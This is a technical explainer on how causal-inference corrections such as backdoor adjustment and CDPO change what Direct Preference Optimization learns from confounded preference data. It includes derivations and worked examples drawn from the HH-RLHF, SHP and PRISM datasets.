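# Causal-inference corrections to Direct Preference Optimization

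## What does DPO estimate, and what would a causal correction change?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on human comparisons of answers. Each training example, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt, two answers, and a label showing which answer a person preferred. Training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other, and a penalty keeps the model close to its starting version. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the method as a replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a longer procedure with the same purpose that requires more computation. Researchers have since developed many variants of DPO.

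Some of those variants draw on causal inference, the part of statistics that studies the effects of changing something, as opposed to what tends to accompany it. They address the concern that a label depends on more than the two answers being compared. It can also depend on the annotator's instructions, the user's purpose, or the tastes of an online community. These circumstances also affect which prompts and answers are judged. A model trained on such data may learn the effects of these circumstances as if they reflected the quality of the answers. Whether a correction helps depends on what quantity DPO estimates, which a short derivation can establish.

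### From a reward to a loss

RLHF starts from a model that has already had some supervised fine-tuning and then adds two stages. The first fits a reward model, a function $r(x,y)$ that scores answer $y$ to prompt $x$. To connect scores with choices it relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, in which the probability that a person prefers one answer is the logistic function of the difference between two rewards:

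$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Because the probabilities depend only on this difference, adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt does not change them. The derivation relies on this fact.

The second stage looks for a model $\pi$ whose answers earn high reward without straying far from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning:

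$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference model.

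RLHF attacks this objective by trial and error, with reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues instead begin from its solution on paper. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation, for each prompt, of the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$ over the model's own answers. Now define a new distribution that folds the reward into the reference model:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big)$$

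In these terms, we minimise $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. Only the first term depends on $\pi$, and it reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the best model is the reference model with each answer reweighted by the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$.

As a recipe this is useless, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), answers of just fifty tokens would already give more than $10^{234}$ terms. But one can also read the equation backwards, as a formula for the reward in terms of the model that is optimal for it:

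$$r(x,y) = \beta\log Z(x) + \beta\,\big(\log\pi^*(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The intractable part now depends on the prompt alone. When this expression replaces both rewards in the Bradley–Terry model, $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. What remains is a probability of preference that contains only $\pi^*$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. DPO puts the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the unknown $\pi^*$ and fits it by maximum likelihood. The implicit reward of an answer is $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the trained model's probability for it to the reference model's:

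$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

With $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the other, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The margin is the difference between the two implicit rewards. As long as the reference model gives every answer nonzero probability, any reward function matches the implicit reward of some model, up to a term that depends only on the prompt, so the change of variables loses no generality in principle.

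DPO is much simpler to run than RLHF. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) describes the second stage of RLHF, which must keep generating new answers, score them with a separately trained reward model and hold the divergence from the reference model steady. These steps are all sensitive to their settings. DPO needs the probabilities of two fixed answers under two models, one of which never changes, and the rest is ordinary classification. In the original DPO experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, this simplicity did not reduce quality. When GPT-4 judged summaries of Reddit posts, DPO beat the human-written reference about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm.

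### What the loss recovers

Take one prompt with two answers, A and B. Let $q$ be the share of labels that favour A and $m$ the margin of A over B. The average loss on this pair is

$$-\,q\log\sigma(m) - (1-q)\log\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)$$

Its derivative with respect to $m$ is $\sigma(m) - q$, so the loss bottoms out where $\sigma(m) = q$. A model free to choose its margin will reproduce the share of labels exactly. In terms of the model's own probabilities,

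$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(B\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B\mid x)} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The left-hand side is the DPO log-ratio, which measures how much training has shifted the odds between A and B. The quantity $q$ is the observational preference, the probability of a label given the prompt and answers in the collected data. The calculation does not depend on why $q$ has its value. If 27% of labels favour A, the optimum is the same whether that is because A is the weaker answer or because of who happened to be judging.

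For a whole dataset, Gopalan and colleagues show that, with unlimited data from a Bradley–Terry model, DPO picks the implicit reward whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, among those the model being trained can express. Closeness is measured by a sum of KL divergences, one for each pair, weighted by how often that pair appears in the dataset. If the model can express the true reward, the sum is zero for that reward whatever the weights. Otherwise, the weights affect which reward DPO picks. In their example, three answers have rewards 1, 2 and 0, and the model has a single parameter, so it can make the first answer more likely only by making the second less likely. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third answers, training raises the probability of the first and lowers that of the second, which is the best, and the average reward falls below its starting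 value.

Besides a flexible enough model, DPO requires that a single reward function can reproduce the observed preferences. Under Bradley–Terry, margins add, so A's margin over C must equal A's margin over B plus B's margin over C. The pooled preferences of people with different tastes may break this rule even if each person's preferences follow it. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that a mixture of Bradley–Terry models is generally not a Bradley–Terry model, and that DPO then ranks answers by their Borda count, the probability that a random annotator prefers an answer to an alternative drawn from the same dataset. The ranking therefore depends on which alternatives the dataset contains, and more data does not remove this dependence. In one of the paper's examples, with two equally common types of annotator, raising the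 share of a third answer from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's order of the other two.

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) analyse DPO without assuming Bradley–Terry. They find that if the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt are independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the loss is lowest when $\pi_\theta$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,(\pi_w/\pi_l)^{1/\beta}$. Independence is a strong simplification. When a prompt has only two answers, choosing one makes the other the loser, and the formula gives twice the log-ratio derived above. It is still clear enough that the trained model favours answers that win more often than they lose, and that anything that shifts those frequencies shifts the model.

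### Conditioning and intervening

A confounder is one thing that can shift them. In preference data it is a variable that influences both which prompts and answers people compare and how they judge them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe a typical case: someone types a query, sees two candidate responses and picks one, and the person's objective affects the kind of query as well as the pick. The value that a confounder takes for one pair is that pair's context, $u$. With $L=1$ for a label that favours the first answer, the observational preference is an average over contexts:

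$$p(L=1\mid x,y_1,y_2) = \sum_u p(L=1\mid x,y_1,y_2,u)\;p(u\mid x,y_1,y_2)$$

This average gives more weight to contexts in which this particular comparison tends to occur. Disagreement among annotators does not by itself create confounding. In the example from Shirali and colleagues, the type of annotator does not affect which answers come up, so the weights are the same for every pair. There is therefore no confounding to remove, although DPO still behaves oddly.

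Causal inference offers another quantity to estimate, the interventional preference. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, a chapter of an introductory textbook, distinguish conditioning on a variable from intervening on it. Conditioning restricts attention to cases where the variable happens to have a given value, while intervening sets the value and so cuts the variable off from its usual causes. For example, ice cream sales and crime both rise in hot weather, so low sales predict less crime, but closing every ice cream shop would not reduce crime. The do-operator denotes an intervention, and the interventional preference $p(L\mid do(x,y_1,y_2))$ is the probability of a label if someone assigned the prompt and both answers regardless of context.

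The intervention here fixes three things at once, a prompt and two answers. Pearl, in *Causal inference in statistics*, gives a rule that covers such cases. Write the joint distribution as a product with one factor for each variable given its direct causes, then strike out the factors for the variables that the intervention sets. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, who build their method CDPO on this reasoning, factor preference data as

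$$p(u)\;p(x\mid u)\;p(y_1,y_2\mid x,u)\;p(L\mid x,y_1,y_2,u)$$

Assigning the prompt and answers by hand removes the second and third factors. The overall mix of contexts stays as it was, and so does the way annotators in a given context respond to a given pair. Summing over $u$ yields the backdoor adjustment:

$$p\big(L=1\mid do(x,y_1,y_2)\big) = \sum_u p(L=1\mid x,y_1,y_2,u)\;p(u)$$

This formula averages the same preferences within each context as the observational preference does, but it weights each context by $p(u)$, how common it is overall, instead of $p(u\mid x,y_1,y_2)$, how common it is for this comparison. When an experimenter has randomised the comparisons, the two sets of weights are equal and no adjustment is necessary.

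Pearl, Glymour and Jewell give a medical example in which the weight given to each sex reverses a drug's apparent effect. Half of 700 patients took the drug. Men recovered more often with it than without it (93% against 87%), and so did women (73% against 69%). Yet in the pooled data, about 78% of those who took it recovered, compared with 83% of those who didn't. This happened because three quarters of those who took it were women, who recovered less often than men with or without the drug. Weighting each sex by its share of all 700 patients gives recovery rates of 83.2% with the drug and 78.2% without it.

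The formula holds only under two conditions. The context must block every "backdoor" path, meaning every route by which a common cause could link the comparison to the label, and it must not be a consequence of the comparison. The time an annotator spends reading would fail the second condition, since long answers take longer to read. Adjusting for every available variable isn't safe, because Pearl warns that some variables increase the bias when adjusted for, even if they were settled before the treatment. The data cannot confirm that the list of common causes is complete, so judging this requires knowing how the data were collected.

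Positivity, the condition that data can partly check, requires each comparison to be possible in every context over which one averages. Otherwise the formula depends on a preference that nobody could have observed. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, a guide to causal methods for anthropologists, distinguishes combinations that cannot occur from those that could occur but are rare or missing in the sample by chance. An analyst can restrict the data to the region where contexts overlap, but the answer then applies only to that region. Positivity is hard to satisfy with preference data because the "treatment" is a prompt together with two long strings of text, and few exact combinations recur even within one context. Any estimate therefore has to rely on a model that generalises from similar texts. DPO has a related limitation even when no causal question is involved. Pan and colleagues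 point out that if an answer appears in no comparison, the loss contains no signal to raise its probability, however good the answer is.

### One prompt, two annotation tasks

Suppose a dataset comes from two annotation tasks of equal size. Annotators choose the more useful answer in the "helpful" task and the safer one in the "harmless" task. One prompt asks how to open a lock without its key. Answer A explains how, while answer B declines and suggests a locksmith. The prompt appears in both tasks, but people who write prompts for the harmless task come up with it far more often.

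| Task | Probability that A beats B | Share of this prompt's appearances | Share of all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.9 | 10% | 50% |
| Harmless | 0.2 | 90% | 50% |

The observational preference, weighted by the third column, is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27. The adjusted preference, weighted by the fourth, is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. The pooled labels favour B, but the adjusted preference narrowly favours A.

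DPO magnifies the difference. At $\beta = 0.1$, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used, a preference of 0.27 corresponds to a DPO log-ratio of ln(0.27/0.73)/0.1, or about −9.9. For 0.55 the log-ratio is about +2.0. If the reference model finds A and B equally likely, a fully trained DPO model would give B about 21,000 times the probability of A, while a model fitted to the adjusted preference would give A a little over seven times the probability of B. At $\beta = 0.5$, their setting for summarisation, the two log-ratios shrink to −2.0 and +0.4 but still have opposite signs. These figures assume that the model can and does reach the minimum of the loss, and a real run that makes one pass over the data may stop well short of it.

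With two contexts, the gap between the observational and the adjusted preference equals the difference in preference between the tasks, multiplied by the share of the prompt's appearances that fall in the helpful task minus that task's share of all data. Here it is 0.7 × (0.1 − 0.5) = −0.28. If annotators in both tasks had judged the pair alike, or if the prompt had been equally common in both, the gap would be zero and a causal correction would change nothing. In this example, the pooled labels favour B whenever fewer than about 43% of the prompt's appearances fall in the helpful task.

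Adjustment also makes the estimate less precise. If the prompt appears 100 times, only ten labels come from the helpful task, and the formula gives them half the total weight. The standard error of the adjusted preference is then about 0.052, against 0.044 for the raw share, so an estimate of 0.55 would lie within one standard error of an even split. With no helpful labels, positivity would fail, and the 0.9 would have to come from other prompts or from an assumption.

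An average preference also differs from an average reward, and backdoor adjustment, as usually written, targets the average preference. Within the tasks, preferences of 0.9 and 0.2 correspond to reward differences of 2.20 and −1.39. Their mean is 0.41, which corresponds to a preference of 0.60 and a DPO log-ratio of +4.1, twice the adjusted figure. Shirali and colleagues argue that the average reward is the natural target when one model has to serve people who disagree. With two equally weighted groups, the two averages always favour the same answer, but with three they can favour different ones. In their summarisation example, two types of annotator mildly prefer a medium-length summary to a short one, and a third strongly prefers the short one. The average preference very slightly favours the medium summary (50.3% by their reward values), while the average reward favours the short one.

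The weights need justification. The even split in the example reflects how the collectors divided their work, which may have little to do with who will use the model. If 70% of the data had come from the harmless task, the same preferences would give an adjusted value of 0.41, and B would win instead. The adjusted value is the preference that would hold if this prompt appeared in each task as often as prompts in general do. A developer might reasonably want to know instead who asks a question about opening locks, and why.

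## When is preference data confounded?

Whether preference data are confounded depends on how they were collected. Pearl's graphs are one way to reason about this, but potential outcomes, the other standard language of causal inference, make it easier to see the required assumptions one at a time.

### Labels for comparisons that nobody made

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar apply potential outcomes to preference learning. The treatment is $t=(x,y_1,y_2)$, the prompt together with the two answers, and the outcome is $L(t)$, the label an annotator would give if assigned that comparison. Every annotator then has a potential label for every possible comparison, including the vast majority they never see. The target is the interventional preference, written here as $p(L(t)=1)$, which is the share of annotators who would favour the first answer if all of them judged this comparison.

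The data contain something else, namely the share among those annotators who did judge the comparison. With $T$ for the comparison an annotator actually received, two assumptions connect the quantities:

$$p(L=1\mid T=t) \;=\; p(L(t)=1\mid T=t) \;=\; p(L(t)=1)$$

The first equality requires consistency, which means the recorded label must be the potential label for exactly that treatment. Consistency fails if $t$ leaves out something that changes the judgement. For instance, *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) compares ratings of the same replies presented as text and as synthetic speech, to isolate the effects of modality and order. If these affect the judgement, a pair of texts has no single potential label unless we also specify how annotators will encounter it.

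The second equality requires unconfoundedness, meaning that the comparison an annotator receives is independent of how that annotator would judge it. This is often plausible only among annotators who share a context. The equation then holds within each context, and backdoor adjustment averages the results across contexts.

The last assumption is positivity, and because exact texts seldom recur, latent positivity is a more realistic requirement. If a label depends on the texts only through a few features, such as accuracy and politeness, it is enough that every combination of those features can occur. If every polite answer in a dataset is also accurate and every rude one inaccurate, a reward for politeness and a reward for accuracy fit the labels equally well, and more data of the same kind will not distinguish them. Latent positivity is hard to check because nobody has a list of the features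 on which people's judgements depend.

### People who write the prompts they judge

Suppose doctors make up a fifth of a medical chatbot's users but send four fifths of its questions about how two particular drugs interact. Answer A gives the mechanism and dosages, while answer B explains the danger in plain words. Doctors choose A 85% of the time, and other users choose it 30% of the time. If users judge the answers to their own questions, the observational preference for A is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.74. If every user were equally likely to receive the question, the preference would be 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.41. Unconfoundedness fails because users who send this prompt are more likely to have medical training, which affects their choice.

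The 0.74 figure is correct for the people who ask the question, and if the same people keep asking it, most of them will want answer A. Problems arise when the link between question and questioner changes. For example, a hospital might give the chatbot to patients, who copy technical phrases from their discharge letters. A model that has learned to answer technical wording in technical language would then serve most of them badly.

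If the answers depend on the user only through the prompt, as in the example, then $p(u\mid x,y_1,y_2)=p(u\mid x)$. Among people who sent a given prompt, the pair of answers gives no further information about who is judging. DPO always compares answers to the same prompt, so its labels measure the causal effect of the answers for the people who sent that prompt, and adjustment changes whose preferences are counted. The comparison between answers is confounded only if context can affect the answers other than through the prompt.

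In PRISM, a dataset of live conversations with language models, a participant's taste can influence both which replies they see and how they rate them. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk et al., 2024) covers 8,011 conversations between 1,500 participants and 21 models, with participants writing the prompts and rating the responses. As *PRISM-X* (2026) describes the procedure, each participant first rated replies from up to four models, and the highest-rated model then produced two replies at each later turn. Someone who likes chatty answers will therefore tend to get a chatty model and then judge its replies by the same taste. The conversation so far only partly indicates which model is replying. This source of confounding is absent from the opening turn, so the opening and later turns call for different assumptions.

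Random assignment removes confounding. Collectors would take prompts from a common pool, generate answers by a rule that doesn't depend on who will judge them, and send each comparison to an annotator at random. The mix of annotators would then be the same for every comparison, up to chance, so no adjustment would be necessary. However, people would judge answers to questions they would never have asked, and a layperson may be unable to tell which account of a drug interaction is accurate. The measured preference would also be an average over the annotators, and randomisation doesn't make them representative of the eventual users.

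Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue for such interventions in data collection. Their experiments illustrate how naive reward models fail and how causally inspired ones can be more robust. DPO maximises the same Bradley–Terry likelihood as an ordinary reward model, so it probably shares these failures, but a remedy designed for reward models may not work for DPO.

### Two tasks in HH-RLHF

Much of the work on causal corrections uses HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was collected. Crowdworkers chatted with language models. At each turn, a worker wrote a message, saw two replies and chose one to continue the conversation. A conversation typically produced about four comparisons. In the helpfulness task, workers asked for advice or assistance and chose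 the more helpful and honest reply. In the red-teaming task, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the *more* harmful one, so their choices must be reversed to get a preference for harmlessness.

The task influences both what workers write and how they choose, so it meets the definition of a confounder. Its influence on the prompts also grows over a conversation, because each prompt includes the earlier turns. The worker's choices steer helpfulness conversations in a beneficial direction and red-teaming conversations in a harmful one. After a few turns, the two tasks may have few comparable prompts, which makes the positivity assumption less plausible.

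Le and colleagues draw a causal graph for this dataset with arrows from the task to the prompt and the label, from the prompt to the two answers, and from the answers to the label. The graph has no arrow from the task to the answers, although they claim such an influence in the text. It also omits an arrow from the prompt to the label. This omission would mean that annotators judge answers without considering the prompt, but it does not harm the adjustment, because the prompt is already part of the treatment.

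The missing arrow from task to answers matters more. A language model sees the conversation and not the worker's instructions, so leaving the arrow out would be reasonable if the same models had served both tasks. But the counts that Bai and colleagues give are very uneven:

| Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
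| Best of several samples, as scored by a preference model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models trained with RLHF | 22,000 | 0 |

The later systems supplied the answers for 63% of the helpfulness comparisons and 5% of the red-teaming ones. So even for a fixed conversation, polished answers are evidence that the comparison came from the helpfulness task. The comparison between answers can therefore be confounded, and the graph should include a link between task and answers.

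Adjusting for the task would account for that link but not for the effects of time. The RLHF models changed roughly weekly over about five weeks, and the workforce also changed during the project. Bai and colleagues think that crowdworker quality probably improved and that experienced workers may have moved towards more esoteric conversations. The date of a comparison could therefore influence the prompt, the answers and the label. So could the worker's identity, especially since about 20 people produced about 80% of the data at one stage. Le and colleagues assume that their recorded context includes every common cause. For HH-RLHF, that context is only the task. The way the data were collected gives good reason to doubt that this is enough, but it does not show how large the remaining bias is.

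### Reddit votes in SHP

The other common test bed is the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which contains 385,563 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits, the topical communities on Reddit. People wrote both the questions and the answers. According to the documentation of the *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset*, Ethayarajh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) inferred each label from the scores of two comments on the same post, without using annotators. A comment's score is one plus its upvotes minus its downvotes.

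Raw scores would be misleading, because early comments get more exposure and so tend to collect more votes. The dataset's creators therefore kept a pair only when the comment written later had the higher score, and labelled that comment as preferred. (Their list of selection rules gives the order the other way round, but their explanation and the field that records the time difference both agree with this version.)

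For SHP, Le and colleagues take the subreddit as the context and add an arrow from context to answers, which their HH-RLHF graph lacks. This is sensible because a forum for academics attracts different questions from a forum for cooks, and its members write different comments and reward different things. SHP's documentation offers some indirect support, warning that a model trained on one subreddit's preferences will predict those of an unrelated subreddit poorly. But a change of topic could cause that even if both communities had the same standards.

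Positivity is a serious obstacle because each post comes from only one subreddit. Voters in the cooking subreddit, for example, did not judge the comments on posts in the legal one. Averaging over all 18 subreddits requires knowing how each would have voted on every post, which can only be extrapolated from other posts.

The graph leaves out the effect of public scores on later votes. A high score attracts further upvotes, so the same two comments might have ended up in the opposite order if a few early voters had behaved differently. The text of a comparison therefore doesn't determine its potential label. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that the collective label may differ from what independent votes would have produced.

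The other is the timing rule, which solves one problem but can create another. Suppose voters are indifferent between detailed and brief comments. Detailed comments take longer to write, so when a post has one of each, the detailed comment comes later in 80% of cases. Suppose also that the later comment wins 30% of the time, whatever its style, because fewer people see it. The rule keeps only the pairs in which the later comment won, so it keeps 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% of all pairs as wins for detail and 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% as wins for brevity. As a result, 80% of the remaining labels favour detail, although the voters had no preference. This is selection bias, because whether a pair enters the data depends on its outcome. Adjusting for the subreddit would not remove it. These figures are invented, and the size of the effect in SHP depends on how closely style and timing are related on Reddit.

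### Problems that random assignment would leave in place

Several other faults in preference data produce similar symptoms, and papers sometimes call them confounding, but they need different remedies. One way to tell them apart is to imagine that the same annotators had judged the same pairs, but with each pair assigned to an annotator at random. This would remove confounding by the annotators' circumstances, but none of the other problems in this table.

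| Problem | How it might arise in the medical chatbot | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Confounding | Doctors ask more of the technical questions and also judge the answers differently | Assign comparisons at random, or adjust for profession |
| Differing preferences | Doctors and patients see the same comparisons equally often but disagree | Train separate models, or choose a rule for combining preferences |
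| Spurious feature | Accurate answers happen to be longer, so the model learns to be long-winded | Add pairs in which length and accuracy come apart |
| Label noise | Users sometimes click on the wrong answer | Collect several labels for each pair |
| Too small a model class | The model cannot make one answer more likely without making a better one less likely | Enlarge the model, or change the mix of comparisons |

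**Differing preferences.** Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for any information that affects people's feedback but that the reward model does not receive, such as the annotator's identity, the objective of the task, the day of the week and momentary lapses. In their mathematical model, the hidden context has the same distribution for every pair, so nothing is confounded, but the results can still be unwelcome. They imagine a college admissions chatbot that learns from students' feedback whether to mention the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users come from richer families and would rather read about something else, the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. Suppose the information is worth 10 units to a poorer student and annoys a richer one by 1 unit. Mentioning it would then bring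 an average gain of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, yet it loses 80% of the comparisons. No causal adjustment will change this, because each comparison already has the right mix of users.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the two tasks of HH-RLHF as an example of hidden context, and Le and colleagues call the same variable a confounder. Both are right. Pooling labels from two objectives is enough to create hidden context, and the task is also a confounder because the two tasks led to different prompts and answers.

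Spurious features such as length are part of the answer, and so part of the treatment, rather than a common cause of treatment and label. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), reward models typically rely on several correlated features of this kind, each of which carries some signal about quality. If the features merely accompany quality in the available texts, latent positivity fails. If annotators like the features themselves, as the paper reports for sycophantic answers, the preference is a causal effect of the text, and a perfectly randomised experiment would reproduce it. Removing that preference means correcting the annotators' judgement, which requires a view about what they should have preferred.

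**Label noise.** If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels flip at random, a preference of $q$ becomes $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)q$. With 10% of labels flipped, 0.8 becomes 0.74. As long as fewer than half the labels flip, this noise pulls preferences towards an even split without reversing them, whereas confounding can reverse them, as it did in the medical example.

Real data contains plenty of inconsistency. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looks at pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person, and counts the scores as conflicting if they differ by 15 points or more. The median annotator gave conflicting scores on more than half of these pairs in PRISM, and on roughly a third in PluriHarms, another dataset of human scores. Some of these differences may be justified, since the prompts are not identical. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers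 only about 63% of the time. We would expect this rate if both groups independently identified the better answer about three times in four, but we might also see it if both were perfectly reliable and applied somewhat different standards. An agreement rate therefore cannot separate noise from differing preferences.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes, as a plausible and testable hypothesis, that annotators' working conditions may systematically shift their labels. Suppose tired annotators prefer shorter answers. Fatigue is then another hidden context if it is equally common for every comparison, but it is a confounder if annotators reach the long conversations at the end of a shift.

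**Too small a model class.** The three-answer example from Gopalan and colleagues is a case of this, and we can use it to calculate how uneven the comparisons must be before DPO goes wrong. The answers A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, as before. The model has one parameter, $\theta$, and gives them probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. In the reference model $\theta=0$, so each answer has a probability of one third.

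The margins follow directly. A's margin over C is $\beta\theta$, and it should be 1. A's margin over B is $2\beta\theta$, and it should be −1. C's margin over B is $\beta\theta$, and it should be −2. No value of $\theta$ satisfies all three. With $n$ for the number of comparisons of each kind, the derivative of the loss at $\theta=0$ shows which way training will go. It raises $\theta$, and with it the probability of A at the expense of B, whenever

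$$n_{AC} \;>\; 2\,n_{AB} + 1.65\,n_{BC}$$

This happens once comparisons of A with C exceed about 65% of the data, if the other two kinds of comparison are equally common. With $\beta=1$ and equal numbers of all three, DPO raises the average reward from 1 to about 1.17. If almost all the comparisons are between A and C, the average reward falls to about 0.85. All the labels are right in both cases, and the reference model gives every answer the same probability, so neither wrong labels nor poor coverage explains the fall. Gopalan and colleagues point out that two-stage RLHF with an accurate reward model would not reduce the average reward, even with the same one-parameter model.

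Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each answer in the training data. A penalty pushes these offsets towards values that would not alter the solution RLHF reaches near the reference model. The offsets absorb the part of the true reward that the model cannot express, so that part no longer distorts the choice of $\theta$. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on a general preference dataset answered 39.3% correctly after AuxDPO, compared with 27.1% after DPO and 25.4% before either. The large gain suggests that the problem is not confined to toy examples, although AuxDPO also adds two free parameters for every training pair, which might help for other reasons.

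Contexts can affect how often comparisons appear as well as how people label them. A subreddit or annotation task that makes some comparisons much more common than others can change what a limited model learns, even if it doesn't affect how anyone judges them. A causal correction that replaces each observational preference with its adjusted value would not help in that case, because the two would already be equal.

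## How does CDPO adjust for a recorded context?

Causal direct preference optimization (CDPO) aims to fit a language model to the adjusted preference instead of the observational one. Le and colleagues published it in March 2026 in the Findings of EACL, a computational linguistics conference. CDPO modifies DPO by adding a context to the prompt as text and averaging the loss over several contexts.

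### From an intervention to a loss

Le and colleagues let the context influence the prompt, the answers and the label. Their identifying assumption, "no unmeasured confounding", is that the recorded context includes every confounder. They do not list positivity as a condition of their theorem, although the adjustment formula also needs it.

The CDPO paper calls the interventional preference the "interventional Bradley–Terry probability". Despite the name, the preferences within each context follow the Bradley–Terry model, but their average across contexts generally does not. CDPO therefore gives each context its own reward, $r(x,y,u)$.

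For a fixed context, the derivation follows DPO's step by step. The reward, in terms of the best model $\pi^*$ for that context, is

$$r(x,y,u) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x,u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,u)} + \beta\log Z(x,u)$$

The normalising term $Z$ now depends on the context as well as the prompt. The two answers in a pair share both, so $\beta\log Z(x,u)$ cancels from the difference between their rewards, as $\beta\log Z(x)$ does in DPO. If the answers had different contexts, such as the labels "helpful" and "harmless", the difference would include $\beta\log Z(x,\text{helpful}) - \beta\log Z(x,\text{harmless})$, which is intractable. CDPO would therefore have to treat a context that can differ between the two answers, such as which system wrote each one, as a single description of the whole pair.

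Because of this cancellation, CDPO needs no separate reward model. It also needs no separate outcome model. In a conventional adjustment, an analyst would fit a model that predicts the label from the comparison and the context, then average its predictions over contexts. In CDPO, the language model makes these predictions through its implicit rewards.

Let $s_\theta(x,y,u)$ be the implicit reward when the prompt includes context $u$, and let $m_u = s_\theta(x,y_w,u) - s_\theta(x,y_l,u)$ be the margin in that context, so that $\sigma(m_u)$ is the model's preference for $y_w$ there. The CDPO loss is

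$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\;\mathbb{E}_{u\sim p(u)}\big[\log\sigma(m_u)\big]$$

With only one context, this is the ordinary DPO loss with a few extra words in every prompt.

### The step that uses Jensen's inequality

Maximum likelihood would call for a slightly different loss. For a single pair, the interventional negative log-likelihood is $-\log \mathbb{E}_u[\sigma(m_u)]$, which averages the preferences and then takes the logarithm. CDPO takes the logarithms first and then averages them. Because the logarithm is concave, Jensen's inequality gives

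$$-\log \mathbb{E}_{u}\big[\sigma(m_u)\big] \;\le\; -\,\mathbb{E}_{u}\big[\log\sigma(m_u)\big]$$

so the CDPO loss is an upper bound on the interventional negative log-likelihood. In their appendix, Le and colleagues print this inequality the wrong way round. They then describe their procedure as optimising an upper bound, which is correct, so the sign is probably a slip, and it does not affect the algorithm. The direction does matter for the argument. Lowering an upper bound guarantees that the likelihood term lies at or below the new value, whereas lowering a lower bound would guarantee nothing.

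The bound can be loose, as the lock-opening prompt shows. Suppose the model gives answer A a preference probability of 0.9 in the helpful context and 0.2 in the harmless one, and the two contexts have equal weight. If A is labelled as the preferred answer, the interventional negative log-likelihood is −ln 0.55, or 0.60, while the CDPO loss is the average of 0.11 and 1.61, or 0.86. If the model instead gave A a probability of 0.55 in both contexts, both losses would be 0.60. The interventional likelihood is the same for these two models because their average preference is the same, but the CDPO loss is lower for the one whose preference does not vary with context.

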